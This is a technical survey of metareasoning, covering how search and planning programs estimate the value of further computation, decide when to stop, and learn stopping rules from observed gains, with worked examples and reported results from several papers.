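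In *Think Fast!*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) tested the in-step version again, comparing it with a controller trained on 10,000 sample problems. They measured excess cost, the amount by which a run's total cost exceeds that of the best possible plan if thinking added no cost. On a racetrack with an obstacle that might block the nearer finish, the in-step version had 37% more excess cost than the trained controller, but it still did better than every fixed ratio of planning to acting that they tried. On a map with patches of radiation, its excess cost was 2.4 times the trained controller's. The agent receives a dose while it thinks, so it should walk to a clean spot before planning. The in-step rule accounts for the dose where the agent stands, but not for the lower dose it would receive by thinking a few steps later.

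### Using the search's own errors

A search can also measure how wrong its estimates have been. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml (2015), in *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, use these errors to decide whether an agent that searches as it travels should pause to search further. Whenever their program expands a position, it compares the position's estimated total cost with that of its best successor. A perfect estimate would not change, so the average rise per step, ε, measures how optimistic the estimates are. If a move is about d steps from the goal, the program takes the standard deviation of its cost to be ε·d. It then calculates the expected gain from switching between the two leading moves, and pauses if the gain exceeds the length of the pause.

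On a map of nested dead ends, the program with the pausing rule reached the goal in 970 time steps, compared with 5,322 without the rule. A*, which plans the whole route before moving, took 166. On another map, A* took 29,578 time steps and the program with the pausing rule took 2,997. Each result comes from a single hand-made map, so the results show that the program can adapt its behaviour, but not how often adapting will help.

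One step in the derivation appears to be backwards. If the pause lets the search advance d′ steps towards the goal, the formula multiplies the variance by 1 − d′/d, which gives the uncertainty that would remain after the pause. But the gain depends on how much the estimate will change during the pause, and that share of the variance is d′/d. For a pause that covers 5 of 100 steps, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.97 ε·d instead of 0.22 ε·d. For a pause long enough to reach the goal, the formula gives a gain of zero, even though such a pause would settle the question.

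### Betting on when a search will finish

Some searches give no answer until they finish. The value of continuing such a search depends on the chance that it will finish in time, so the program needs to forecast its own running time. These forecasts are hard to score because a search on a given problem takes one definite time, and nobody can observe the probability distribution that a good forecaster should have given.

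*Evaluating Distributional Predictions of Search Time* (Mariasin, Coles and colleagues, 2024) scores such predictions with a betting game called "put up or shut up". Partway through a search, the forecaster is given a deadline and a price θ between 0 and 1. It can decline and score nothing, or pay θ and receive 1 if the search finishes before the deadline. If its forecast probability of finishing in time is p, it should bet whenever p is at least θ. The final score averages over many prices, deadlines and problems. Averaged over every price from 0 to 1, a forecast of p earns p − p²/2 if the search finishes in time and −p²/2 if it doesn't. The expected score is highest when p is the true probability, so a forecaster gains nothing by overstating or understating it.

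They show with a small example that a more accurate forecaster can lose. A search will take another 100 or 101 steps, with equal probability, and the deadline is 100 steps away. Forecaster A names a single number, never off by more than 1, and treats it as certain. B's central guess can be off by 2, but B spreads its probability evenly over the five values centered on it.

| Stake | Prize | A's average profit | B's average profit |
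|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 6 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.50 | 2.10 |

A does better only at even odds. When the stake is high, it bets too readily because it doesn't allow for its own error, and when the stake is low, it passes up bets that are worth the risk.

The experiments used A* on the 15-puzzle, with two different distance estimates, and on a puzzle about sorting a stack of pancakes. One forecast of the remaining time multiplies the estimated distance to the goal by the expansion delay, the average number of expansions between a position and its parent. As a single number, this forecast scored between 0.71 and 0.76, where 0 is the worst possible result and 1 is perfect hindsight. Mariasin and colleagues then used the errors in the distance and the expansion delay on solved training problems to turn the forecast into a distribution. This scored between 0.91 and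 0.93, the best or joint best result in all three tests.

A neural network had the smallest error on the pancake puzzle but scored only 0.84 there. On the 15-puzzle it scored 0.76 and 0.72, less than the 0.83 and 0.87 that a player would get by declining every bet. Part of any high score on the 15-puzzle, including the winning ones, therefore comes from knowing that most searches will miss the deadline.

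The game allows only one decision, but a real program can continue searching for a while, check its progress again and then decide. Mariasin and colleagues suggest adding a third choice, which is to spend a short time searching before placing the bet.

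## Learning from observed gains

A program can also learn what a computation is worth by measuring what similar computations gained in earlier searches. Russell recommended this for decisions too complex for a formula, and he and Wefald had already taken up the idea in *Adaptive Learning of Decision-Theoretic Search Control Knowledge* (1989). The statistics in Russell's Othello program described how a position's value would change, so he still needed a formula to turn them into a gain. A program that records the gains themselves does not need to estimate a density or compute an integral.

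### The procedure

1. Collect sample problems like the ones the program will face.
2. Run the search on each problem. Before every computation, record the features, which are quantities that the program can read cheaply from its belief state, such as the gap between the two leading options.
3. Note which option the program would choose if it stopped, run the computation, and note the choice again.
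4. Measure the quality of both choices with a judge that is better informed than the search. The difference is the observed gain.
5. Fit a function ĝ that predicts the observed gain from the features.
6. On a new problem, evaluate ĝ for each possible computation and run the one whose predicted gain exceeds its cost by the most. Stop when no predicted gain exceeds the cost.

The judge can take hours on each problem because it runs only during training. In use, the program only has to read a few features and evaluate ĝ.

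A single observed gain predicts the next one poorly. In the first worked example, a simulation of option B changed the choice one time in four and gained 0.2 when it did. Most records of that simulation are therefore zeros, and their average, 0.05, is the gross gain. Fitting ĝ by least squares recovers this average, because the mean minimises the total squared error. Minimising the absolute error would give the median, which is zero, so the program would never run the simulation, even though it is worth running at any cost below 0.05. The records have a standard deviation of 0.087, so estimating the average with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 300 of them.

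### A linear model for refining policies

Horsch and Poole (1999), in *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement*, applied the idea to a program that builds policies for decisions under uncertainty. A policy prescribes an action for every combination of observations. Their program starts with a policy that ignores all observations, and each computation, or refinement, makes the action in one situation depend on one more observation. For example, a robot that always turned left might now turn left only when its north sensor detects a wall. Unlike a chess program, their program can calculate the expected value of its current policy at any point, under its model of the problem, but it can't calculate in advance how much further refinement would add.

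Like simulations, refinements sometimes pay only in combination. If the right action depends on whether two yes-or-no observations agree, neither observation helps alone. Horsch and Poole therefore estimated the total gain still available and gave each possible refinement an equal share:

share = (D* − D) / n

Here D is the value of the current policy, D* is the value of the best possible policy, and n is the number of situations the program could refine next. The program doesn't know D*, so a trained model predicts it.

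They generated 100 small random problems, each with one yes-or-no decision and eight yes-or-no observations, and solved them exactly. They also ran the refinement program on each problem and recorded D, n and a score H at every step. The program already used H to choose its next refinement. H is the probability of a situation multiplied by the ratio of the second-best action's value to the best action's value, so it is high when the situation is likely and the two best actions are nearly equal in value.

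From each run they kept only the record at the tenth step. Successive records from one run are not independent, and at the tenth step the program was usually still far from the best policy, which it took about 60 steps to reach on average. Curved surfaces fitted the 100 points closely but predicted negative values, or values above 1, outside the range of the data. Horsch and Poole chose a plane instead:

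D* = 0.1328 + 0.8415 D + 0.1753 H

The typical error was about 0.025 on the 100 training points and 0.034 on all 25,300 records from the same runs.

Horsch and Poole then tested the formula on 16 much larger problems, made by combining four mazes with four robots that differed in how reliable their sensors and movements were. The robot couldn't observe its own position. It received 1 if it reached the goal within ten moves and 0 otherwise. There were about 2⁶⁰ possible combinations of observations and past actions, too many to solve the problems exactly. However, they knew that the best value was 1.0 in the two mazes where they could construct a perfect policy.

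Over 30 refinements on each problem, the predicted optimum averaged 0.19 above the value of the current policy and 0.027 above that of the best known policy. The second average is small because errors in opposite directions cancel, and its standard deviation was 0.14. In the two solved mazes, the first predictions were 0.334 and 0.327, and the last were 1.07 and 1.08, which no policy can achieve. Across all 16 problems, the final predictions averaged 0.13 above the best known value. The early predictions were probably low because the training data came only from tenth steps, so it had no examples of how much a program can gain from a policy it has barely begun to refine.

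For comparison, they fitted the same kind of plane to 40 smaller mazes with five moves:

D* = 0.0388 + 0.9252 D + 0.1384 H

Its final predictions on the 16 test problems averaged 0.07 above the best known value. The smaller mazes were still too large to solve exactly, so the values used for fitting can't have been the true optima.

Horsch and Poole plot one maze in detail, with a computation penalty that grows exponentially with the number of refinements. The policy's value minus the penalty peaked after 3 refinements. Their rule stops when the next refinement's share is smaller than its penalty. It stopped at step 10 with the formula from the random problems and at step 6 with the formula from the small mazes.

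The rule ran too long for two reasons. The first is that the predicted gap never closes. Subtracting D from the first formula gives a gap of 0.1328 − 0.1585 D + 0.1753 H. The prediction of 1.07 for a perfect policy implies that H was still about 0.55 after 30 steps, and with H that high the formula predicts a gap of at least 0.07 for any policy, even a perfect one. For a policy worth 0.5, the first formula predicts a gap of 0.15 and the second predicts 0.08, which is why training on similar problems made the rule stop sooner.

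The other reason is how the rule divides the gap. D* − D includes everything that a long series of refinements could add, including refinements of situations that the program has not yet separated. Dividing it by the n refinements available now credits each with gains that need many later steps, while the rule subtracts the cost of only one step. If the gap is 0.15 and n is 6, the rule values the next refinement at 0.025, even if it would take fifty refinements to collect the 0.15. The even split makes this worse when H is a good guide, because the program then makes the best refinements first and later ones gain less than their share.

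### What counts as a gain

Most programs can't calculate the quality of their own decisions, so the trainer has to choose a substitute. The program's own estimate is the easiest to record, but a gain measured with it can have the wrong sign.

In the earlier case, A is worth 0.7 and B's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the program simulates B once and uses the raw average as its estimate, one success gives B an estimated success rate of 1.

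| Result of the simulation | Choice | Program's estimate | True expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success (probability ½) | B | 1.00 | 0.667 |
| Failure (probability ½) | A | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| Average | | 0.85 | 0.683 |

The simulation lost 0.017 because the program switched to B on weak evidence, although it had estimated a gain of 0.15. A predictor trained on the program's estimates would recommend such simulations everywhere.

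*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 12 million online games to study whether people think longer when thinking is worth more. According to *Science of Chess*, a column on chess.com, the researchers asked the chess program Stockfish for its best move at a search depth of 1 and again at depth 15. They measured the value of thinking further as the difference between Stockfish's depth-15 evaluations of the two moves.

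Players spent more time in positions where this value was higher, and the relationship was closer for stronger players. It was also closer when Russek and colleagues considered only the information available to the player at the time. We would expect this if players use something like ĝ, because they can't know what further thought will gain in a particular position but can recognise the kind of position in which it usually gains something.

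If the deeper search both chooses a move and grades it, the measured gain can hardly ever be negative, because the search has already rated that move highest. Errors in its ratings also inflate the gain, just as noise in the inner simulations did earlier. The inflation is largest where several moves are about equally good, which is also where further search matters least. A trainer can remove it by grading the original move and the new one with a separate search whose errors are independent.

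When the trainer has reliable answers, the program can learn from them. In *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to search in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The answers came from an ordinary tree search that ran about 2,000 simulations per move and solved about 92% of the 250,000 levels. The network had 25 simulations per move in the main experiments. Guez and colleagues scored it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the move the tree search had chosen.

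This score is easy to use in training, but it measures confidence rather than decision quality. If a simulation raises the probability of the labelled move from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises by 0.59, but a program that always plays its most probable move may still make the same choice. The score also penalises a move that is just as good as the labelled one.

### When free computation makes choices worse

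A sound searcher cannot expect to lose from a computation that costs nothing. The argument needs four premises:

1. The computation is free, and the world does not change while it runs.
2. Every option that was open before the computation is still open afterwards.
3. The searcher's estimates are sound both before and after the result, so that options it values at 0.6 turn out to be worth 0.6 on average.
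4. The searcher takes the option with the highest updated estimate.

Let a be the option the searcher would choose now, and let r be the result. By premises 2 and 4, the searcher's choice after r has an estimate at least as high as a's:

maxᵢ E(Uᵢ | b, r) ≥ E(Uₐ | b, r)

This holds for every r, so it also holds on average. By premise 3, the average of the right-hand side is a's present estimate, E(Uₐ | b), since a sound searcher cannot predict which way its own estimate will move. By premise 1, we can compare the two sides directly, because the computation used no resources and no option lost value in the meantime. The gross gain is therefore zero or more, and it is zero when no result would give the searcher a reason to switch.

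If the average observed gain is negative by more than chance would explain, at least one premise must be false, or the judge is wrong. The trainer can test these possibilities separately. Repeating the searches with the world paused shows whether delay caused the loss. If the program overwrites its old answer, keeping a copy makes premise 2 hold again. Comparing estimates with outcomes tests premise 3, and in the table above it would show that options estimated at 1.00 are worth only 0.667. Replacing the raw average with (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) corrects those estimates. Premise 4 fails in some very successful programs, since Monte Carlo tree search commonly plays the move it has simulated most often, even if another has a higher estimate.

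A predictor trained on measured quality can learn to predict when further search will make a program's choices worse, so that the program can stop. The formula for the gross gain cannot predict such a loss, because it assumes sound estimates and so never gives a negative value. This matters for language-model agents, some of which do worse after reasoning for longer.

The argument is about averages, so a single computation can still make the choice worse. When B succeeds twice in a row, the searcher rightly switches to it, but the switch is a loss whenever B's true success rate is below 0.7. The training data should include these losses. Suppose a useless computation is equally likely to make the choice better or worse by 0.1. If the trainer treats the losses as noise and records them as zero, the computation appears to gain 0.05 on average.

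### Computations that never ran

A program has records only for the computations it ran, and it did not choose those at random. Suppose another computation would gain 0.04 in half of all belief states and nothing in the other half, and the program's existing rule computes only in the useful half, so every recorded gain is 0.04. If the features used for ĝ do not distinguish the two halves, ĝ predicts 0.04 everywhere, twice the true average. If each computation uses resources worth 0.03, a program using ĝ would always compute and would lose 0.01 on average each time.

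The bias can also make computation look harmful. Neuroscience News, in *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions*, reports a study of professional chess tournaments in which longer thinking went with worse moves, even among positions of equal objective difficulty. Silicon Canals, apparently describing the same study, adds that players with more time overall tended to play better moves, but the moves they spent longest on within a game tended to be worse. A player who soon finds a convincing move plays it, so players mostly think for a long time when no convincing move has appeared. A predictor trained on these records could learn that thinking lowers the quality of moves, when long thinking times mainly reflect which positions gave the players trouble.

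To avoid this, the trainer can run every sample search to a fixed length, even when a sensible program would stop sooner. Horsch and Poole's training runs all went past the tenth step, so their 100 points do not have this bias. If full-length runs take too long, the trainer can let a random tenth of the searches continue past their normal stopping point and count each record from beyond that point ten times.

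Choosing between computations raises the same difficulty, since running one leaves the others unmeasured. But a program can save its belief state, try one computation, then restore the saved state and try another. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses this kind of branching to train a controller that builds a user profile for a personalised language model, one piece at a time, and decides when the profile is good enough. From a given profile, the trainer samples a limited tree of possible continuations, and the controller could stop at any profile in the tree. Branches outside the tree get no label, so the controller still has to generalise to them.

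### Credit for delayed gains

A program trained on the gain from each step can learn to stop too early, even if the gains are measured without bias. Suppose a search's decision quality is 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and then 0.62 as it proceeds, and each step costs 0.02.

| Step | Quality before | Quality after | Gain of this step, less its cost | Net value of continuing to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
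| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A predictor trained on the gain of each step learns that step 1 has no value, so a program that uses it never reaches step 3. But the whole search gains 0.12 and costs 0.06, so starting it has a net value of 0.06.

One remedy is to label each step with the best net result reachable from it, as in the last column. *Less Is Personal* does this in its sampled trees, labeling each action with the value of the best continuation found after it, net of cost. It then trains the controller to match the margin between stopping and continuing.

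This works when the program could have known which continuation to take. When results depend on chance, picking the best continuation in hindsight overstates the value of continuing. Suppose again that the options are A and B, with simulations of B costing 0.01 each and a limit of three. If the trainer credits the first simulation with the best stopping point in each recorded run, the credit averages 0.0133, while the true value is 0.0067. For example, when B succeeds twice and then fails, the trainer counts the run as though the searcher had stopped after two simulations, although it had no reason to stop there. If each simulation cost 0.015, hindsight labels would still give the first one a value of 0.005, while even the best plan that starts with it would lose 0.0025.

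Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, avoids this by averaging over results before it chooses between continuing and stopping. It can use the gains of single steps as rewards because they add up to the total gain. Writing bₜ for the belief state after step t, the rewards for a search of T steps sum to

[D(b₁) − D(b₀) − c] + [D(b₂) − D(b₁) − c] + … + [D(b_T) − D(b_T₋₁) − c] = D(b_T) − D(b₀) − cT

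Every intermediate quality is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The starting quality D(b₀) does not depend on what the program does next. Maximising the sum of the rewards is therefore the same as maximising the quality of the final choice minus the total cost of the search.

With these rewards, the value of a computation obeys

VOC(C | b) = E( D(b′) − D(b) − c + max{0, max VOC(C′ | b′)} )

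The zero is the value of stopping. The equation rearranges the earlier definition of the value of computation so that every term is either an observed gain or a prediction about the next state. A learner starts with rough predictions and repeatedly corrects each one towards the right-hand side. In the example, it first learns that step 3 is worth 0.10. Step 2 is then worth 0 − 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.08, and step 1 is worth 0.06.

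The cancellation works only if the learner counts falls as well as rises. If the trainer rewards rises and ignores falls, a search that switches between answers worth 0.5 and 0.6 receives a reward of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.04 on each round trip, so the program learns to keep switching forever. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) studies this kind of failure in general. Researchers often add artificial rewards to speed up learning, and an agent can become fixated on them, as when one stares at a screen of random noise. The paper treats every added reward as a form of reward shaping and gives broad criteria under which the harm stays bounded.

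The quality estimates used during a search can be rough if the final evaluation is good. Let Φ be a rough estimate of quality. The trainer gives a reward of Φ(b′) − Φ(b) for each step from state b to state b′. When the search ends, it adds the carefully judged quality of the final choice minus Φ of the final state. In the total reward, every Φ term cancels except the one for the starting state, so errors in Φ can slow down learning but cannot change which behaviour is best. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this potential-based shaping. A chess program could therefore receive quick, unreliable grades during a search and one slow, reliable grade at the end.

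### How far ahead to give credit

In principle, a learner should credit each step with all the gain that follows it, but that credit is very noisy. Guez and colleagues' network makes many choices over 25 simulations, and all of them affect the final move. When that move is right, it is hard to tell which choices helped.

Guez and colleagues reduced the noise in two ways. First, they credited simulation m with the improvement from just before m to the end, instead of with the final score, because a simulation can't affect what happened earlier. This change leaves the average credit correct. Second, they multiplied the improvement made k simulations after m by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor. With γ = 1, the credit covers all the improvement from m onward. With γ = 0, it covers only the improvement from m itself, which they link to Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption.

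The network learned better with γ below 1, although the advantage shrank late in training. It always ran a fixed number of simulations with no penalty for running them, so it learned which simulation to run next but not when to stop. For a program that decides when to stop, discounting can also prevent a worthwhile search from starting. In the example with a gain of 0.12 at step 3, a discount factor of 0.5 makes step 1 worth −0.02 − 0.01 + 0.025 = −0.005, so the program doesn't start. It starts only if γ is above about 0.56.

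With 25 simulations, the trained network solved 84% of Sokoban levels. An ordinary tree search with a learned evaluation function solved about 30% with the same number and needed twenty times as many to match the network. A stronger version of the tree search, which also used a learned policy to suggest moves, solved about 65%. Choosing simulations well may not explain most of the network's advantage, because the network also learned what to remember about each position and how to combine results, and it did reasonably well even when it chose simulations at random.

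In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay used reinforcement learning with shaping rewards to choose simulations in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The learner started from the bandit rule UCT, and the policy it learned beat UCT when the number of computations was small.

### Judging only the end result

A trainer can avoid grading intermediate answers by penalizing the program for each computation and grading only its final action. Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, did this with a simulated spaceship that can fire its thrusters only once and must reach a target 11 time steps later, as the gravity of up to five planets bends its path. One part of the program proposes a thrust. Another part, the manager, decides whether to fire or to test the proposal in a simulation first. The program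 can run up to ten simulations and uses the results to revise its proposal. The total loss is how badly the ship misses plus a fixed penalty τ for each simulation, and the manager learns by reinforcement to reduce it.

Simulating proposals before acting greatly reduced the loss. With five planets, a program that acted on its first proposal had an average loss of 0.583, excluding any penalty for computing. The loss fell to 0.068 with a perfect simulator, 0.117 with a learned simulator designed for interacting objects, and 0.375 with a simpler learned simulator.

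Hamrick and colleagues compared the manager with programs that ran a fixed number of simulations. They chose the best fixed number for each value of τ after seeing the results. The manager's total loss was still 15% lower with the perfect simulator and 11% lower with the good learned one (medians over the values of τ). It did this by running more simulations in scenes where the program's first proposal would have missed by more.

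The manager also did better than the best fixed number of simulations when the penalty for each simulation was zero or nearly zero. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that stopping once a good solution turns up can help. This is consistent with a failure of premise 2, because their program acts on its latest proposal rather than the best one it has tested, so another round of simulation and revision can replace a good answer with a worse one.

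Learning from the end result was less reliable when the manager had more to decide. When it could choose between the good learned simulator and the simpler one, the manager usually chose the good one unless its charge was much higher. But Hamrick and colleagues trained versions with different charges, and only 9% of them had a lower total loss than the best fixed program. They attribute part of this to a term in the training objective that rewards random choices, which reinforcement learners often need to keep trying alternatives. When the charge for simulating is very high, the best policy is to fire immediately, but the term pushes the manager towards simulating anyway. With the simpler simulator alone, the manager did very badly on average, and its results varied widely from run to run.

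The controller that Budd and colleagues trained in 2026 extends this approach to an agent that plans as it travels. In each training run, the controller faces a random problem and chooses at every step between planning and moving. Its reward is minus the actual cost of that step. Training doesn't require a measure of plan quality, because a bad plan leads to higher costs later in the journey. The controller can therefore learn to delay its planning. On one of the radiation maps, it planned for four periods at the start, moved to a place with low radiation and planned for longer there. During the rest of the roughly 80-step journey, it planned only once more.

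Budd and colleagues tested the controller on 1,000 new problems from the same source as its training problems. They point out that the training problems must be representative of those the agent will face. Because the controller is separate from the planner, it can wait until the planner's route happens to pass a safe place for thinking, but it cannot send the agent to one. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, also judge whole searches, but their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, adjusts only a few weights on hand-made estimates of a computation's value.

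## The features that predict a gain

A predictor ĝ can give two belief states different estimates only if some feature differs between them. The gross gain is the chance that a computation changes the choice, multiplied by the average improvement when it does. A useful feature therefore helps predict one of those two quantities or the time the computation takes. It must also be quick to read. If a simulation takes a second and reading the features before it takes another, the program can run only half as many simulations in the same time. Those simulations must then improve its choice more than the full number of unguided ones would.

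### Five common features

The gap between the two best options affects both how likely a computation is to change the choice and how much that change would gain. In the normal formula with s = 0.2, simulating the runner-up gains 0.080 when the two options are level, 0.040 when they are 0.1 apart and 0.006 when they are 0.3 apart. If the gap is large enough, the computation has no value. *DeepJEPA* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for planners that score many candidate plans, keep the best few and generate new candidates similar to those. A refinement that changes every score by less than half the gap between the worst plan kept and the best plan dropped can't change which plans survive. If that gap is 0.04, a refinement that moves scores by at most 0.015 doesn't affect the next round, even if it makes the scores much more accurate.

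Another feature is s, the spread of an estimate. Programs that can't calculate it often use a stand-in, such as the number of simulations an option has had or the standard deviation of those simulations' results. But uncertainty alone is a poor guide to value. In an example of Tuisov's, with numbers filled in, a program must guess two unknown facts. One is the result of a fair coin toss, and a wrong guess loses 0.01. The other is true one time in ten, and a wrong guess loses 1. Looking up the coin toss gives 1 bit of information and looking up the other fact gives only 0.47 bits, so a program that maximised information would look up the coin toss. It would gain 0.005 on average, when looking up the other fact would have gained 0.1.

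Tuisov also proves that if no wrong decision can lose more than 1, and the loss depends only on the quantity the information is about, the one-step gain is at most √(I/2), where I is the information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For example, a computation that gives 0.0002 nats can gain at most 0.01. A program can therefore use information to discard computations, but not to rank the ones that remain.

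How often a case arises limits what a program can gain by refining its rule for that case. Suppose a delivery program has a separate rule for each kind of weather. A better snow rule would gain 0.3 on each snowy day, and a better rain rule would gain 0.02 on each rainy day. If it snows one day in a hundred and rains one day in two, the better snow rule gains an average of 0.003 a day and the better rain rule gains 0.01. Horsch and Poole's score H combined the frequency of a case with the gap between the two best actions.

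A recent change in the leading option can help predict another. Suppose that in past searches, the leader changed during the next 100 simulations 30% of the time if it had changed during the last 100, and 3% of the time if it had not. If a change gains 0.05 on average, another 100 simulations are worth 0.015 in the first case and 0.0015 in the second.

The remaining budget matters because some computations are worthwhile only in combination. In the earlier problem of options A and B, where each simulation of B reduces the payoff by 0.01, the first simulation is worth −0.01 if the program can run only one, 0.0017 if it can run two and 0.0067 if it can run three. The belief state is the same in all three cases, so a predictor that uses only the belief state would give them the same value.

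### A mixture of limits

Callaway and colleagues took their features from theory instead of collecting plausible signals. Since the value of a computation lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information, they predicted it with a weighted average of such limits:

predicted VOC = w₁·G₁ + w₂·VPI + w₃·VPI_sub − w₄·c

G₁ is the one-step gain. VPI is the value of perfect information about every unknown, so it can greatly overestimate what a computation is worth when that computation bears on only a few of them. VPI_sub is therefore the value of perfect information about only the relevant unknowns. If the computation simulates one option, the relevant unknown is that option's success rate. If it inspects one place on a map, the relevant unknowns are the rewards at all the places on any path through it.

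The first three weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The cost weight w₄ lies between 1 and the largest number of computations the program may run, so that it can also account for the cost of later computations.

In the example with options A and B, only B is uncertain, so VPI and VPI_sub are equal. If the mixture has weights of 0.52 on the one-step gain, 0.48 on the gain from perfect information and 2 on the cost of 0.01, the program simulates whenever the weighted average of the two gains exceeds 0.02.

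| Successes, failures of B | One-step gain | Perfect information | Weighted average | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.0450 | 0.0216 | Simulate |
| 1, 0 | 0.0333 | 0.0810 | 0.0562 | Simulate |
| 2, 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0600 | 0.0418 | Simulate |
| 3, 0 | 0.0067 | 0.0336 | 0.0196 | Stop |
| 2, 1 | 0 | 0.0393 | 0.0188 | Stop |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.0230 | 0.0110 | Stop |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.0090 | 0.0043 | Stop |

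This is exactly the optimal plan from backward induction. If w₄ were 1, no choice of the other weights would reproduce it, because any weight on perfect information large enough to start the search would also make the program continue after three successes. The predictions are rough, since the mixture predicts a value of 0.0016 for the first simulation and the true value is 0.0067. But with only one kind of computation, the program only needs the sign of the prediction to be right.

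For the same reason, Callaway and colleagues choose the weights by policy search rather than fitting them to observed gains. Policy search scores each set of weights by running the whole program with it on 1,000 or more simulated problems. The score is the average reward from the program's final decisions minus the cost of its computations. Bayesian optimisation then picks the next set to try. Only three weights are free, so a few dozen trials can be enough. To avoid choosing weights that were just lucky, they rerun the best few sets on thousands of new problems and keep the one that scores highest.

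### How close the mixture comes

Callaway and colleagues first tested how well the features predict the value of computation, using a problem small enough to solve exactly. A program must predict a yes-or-no outcome, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, and can first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, each at a cost. They calculated the exact value of gathering another piece in every belief state and regressed it on the one-step gain, the value of perfect information and the cost. The three features explained 90.8% to 100% of the variance, depending on the cost.

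The weights changed a great deal with the cost of evidence, so weights fitted at one cost are wrong at another. When each piece of evidence cost 0.001, the best fit was 0.46·G₁ + 0.76·VPI − 4.5·c. At a cost of 0.1 it was 1.00·G₁ + 0.00·VPI − 1.00·c, which is just the one-step value. The one-step value is exact at that cost because a second piece of evidence would never be worth its cost. When evidence costs little, a long search lies ahead, so the value of perfect information is a better guide and the predictor has to subtract the cost of several later pieces.

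On this problem, policy search found weights that scored at most 5.19% below the optimum and, on average, 20.3% above the one-step rule. Callaway and colleagues then moved to harder problems. In the first, the program simulates between two and five options with unknown success rates and then chooses one. In the second, it plans a route through a branching tree of up to 127 places, each worth 1 or −1, and each computation reveals one place's value. The scores below are averages over many costs of computation, and the planning scores are per move.

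| Rule | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.6596 | – |
| Blinkered | 0.6559 | 0.368 |
| Mixture of limits | 0.6535 | 0.392 |
| One-step | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep network | 0.58 | – |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

On the options problem, the blinkered rule of Hay and colleagues did slightly better than the mixture, but only when the penalty for each computation was very small. The rule assumes that each computation informs a single option, so it does not carry over directly to planning, where one place lies on many routes. Callaway and colleagues therefore built a recursive version, and the mixture beat it. They could calculate the optimal plan only for the two smallest trees, where it scored 0.373 and the mixture scored 0.367.

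The deep network learned from more than 200,000 practice problems, while the mixture needed about 35,000, including the reruns. The network was an off-the-shelf learner, so a better-tuned one might have closed some of the gap. But the network had to learn from rewards alone the information that the limits on value provide directly.

### When features repay their cost

These scores ignore the time it takes to compute the features. Callaway and colleagues tested whether the method is still worthwhile when that time counts, in a scenario where an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city loses 1 unit, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits hard loses 20, so evacuation is the better choice when the chance of a hard hit is above 5%. Each city starts with a 10% chance of a hard hit, and the manager can run weather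 simulations, one at a time, to revise that estimate.

The one-step rule fails here from the start. A simulation that shows no serious damage lowers a city's risk from 10% to exactly 5%, where evacuating and staying have the same expected loss, so the first simulation alone gains nothing. If a second one also shows no damage, the risk drops to 3.3%, and staying has an expected loss a third of a unit lower than evacuating. The probability that both show no damage is 0.855, so together they have an expected gain of 0.285.

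Using the mixture to choose the next simulation took about 1 millisecond with 10 cities and 3 milliseconds with 30, while a simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Callaway and colleagues counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, and the program still ran at most one fewer simulation over the whole day. It made better evacuation decisions than a program that spread its simulations evenly, and the advantage was larger with 30 cities than with 10.

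Further tests used unrealistically fast simulations, so that choosing one took about as long as running it. The mixture still often won with half as many simulations as its rival. It stopped being worthwhile only when running a simulation took much less time than choosing one.

An even spread is an easy baseline to beat, though. A harder test would be to compare the method with a rule that takes almost no time to apply, such as simulating whichever city is closest to the 5% threshold. The comparison also leaves out the time spent finding the weights. Callaway and colleagues suggest the method for problems that recur often enough to justify the training and whose computations take long enough to justify calculating the features.

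They name two further limits. First, the time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Twenty yes-or-no unknowns already have about a million combinations, and the program has to recalculate the feature after every result. Sampling can replace the exact calculation, but it adds the errors described earlier for simulated gains. Second, the program needs an exact model of its own workings, including the possible results of each computation and their probabilities.

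### Planning strategies for people

Later work applied the method to finding planning strategies that people can learn. In *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021), the planner sees a map of places with hidden rewards, loses one point for each reward it chooses to reveal, and then travels a single route to one of several goals.

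Consul and colleagues found a bias in the original mixture. Its perfect-information features include the value of what many later computations would reveal, while its cost feature counts only one computation, and a single cost weight can't correct this for every place at once. The program therefore favoured places where many paths meet, even when their rewards did not matter. The corrected cost feature counts all the computations that each benefit feature assumes, using the same weights as the benefits. If half the weight is on the one-step gain and half on perfect information about ten places, it counts 5.5 computations.

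Choosing a goal before planning a route to it, and merging neighbouring places before calculating the features, also cut the running time. On a map with five goals, the average time fell from 203 seconds to 0.27 seconds. Within eight hours of computing, the original method could handle maps of up to 36 places and the new one up to 540.

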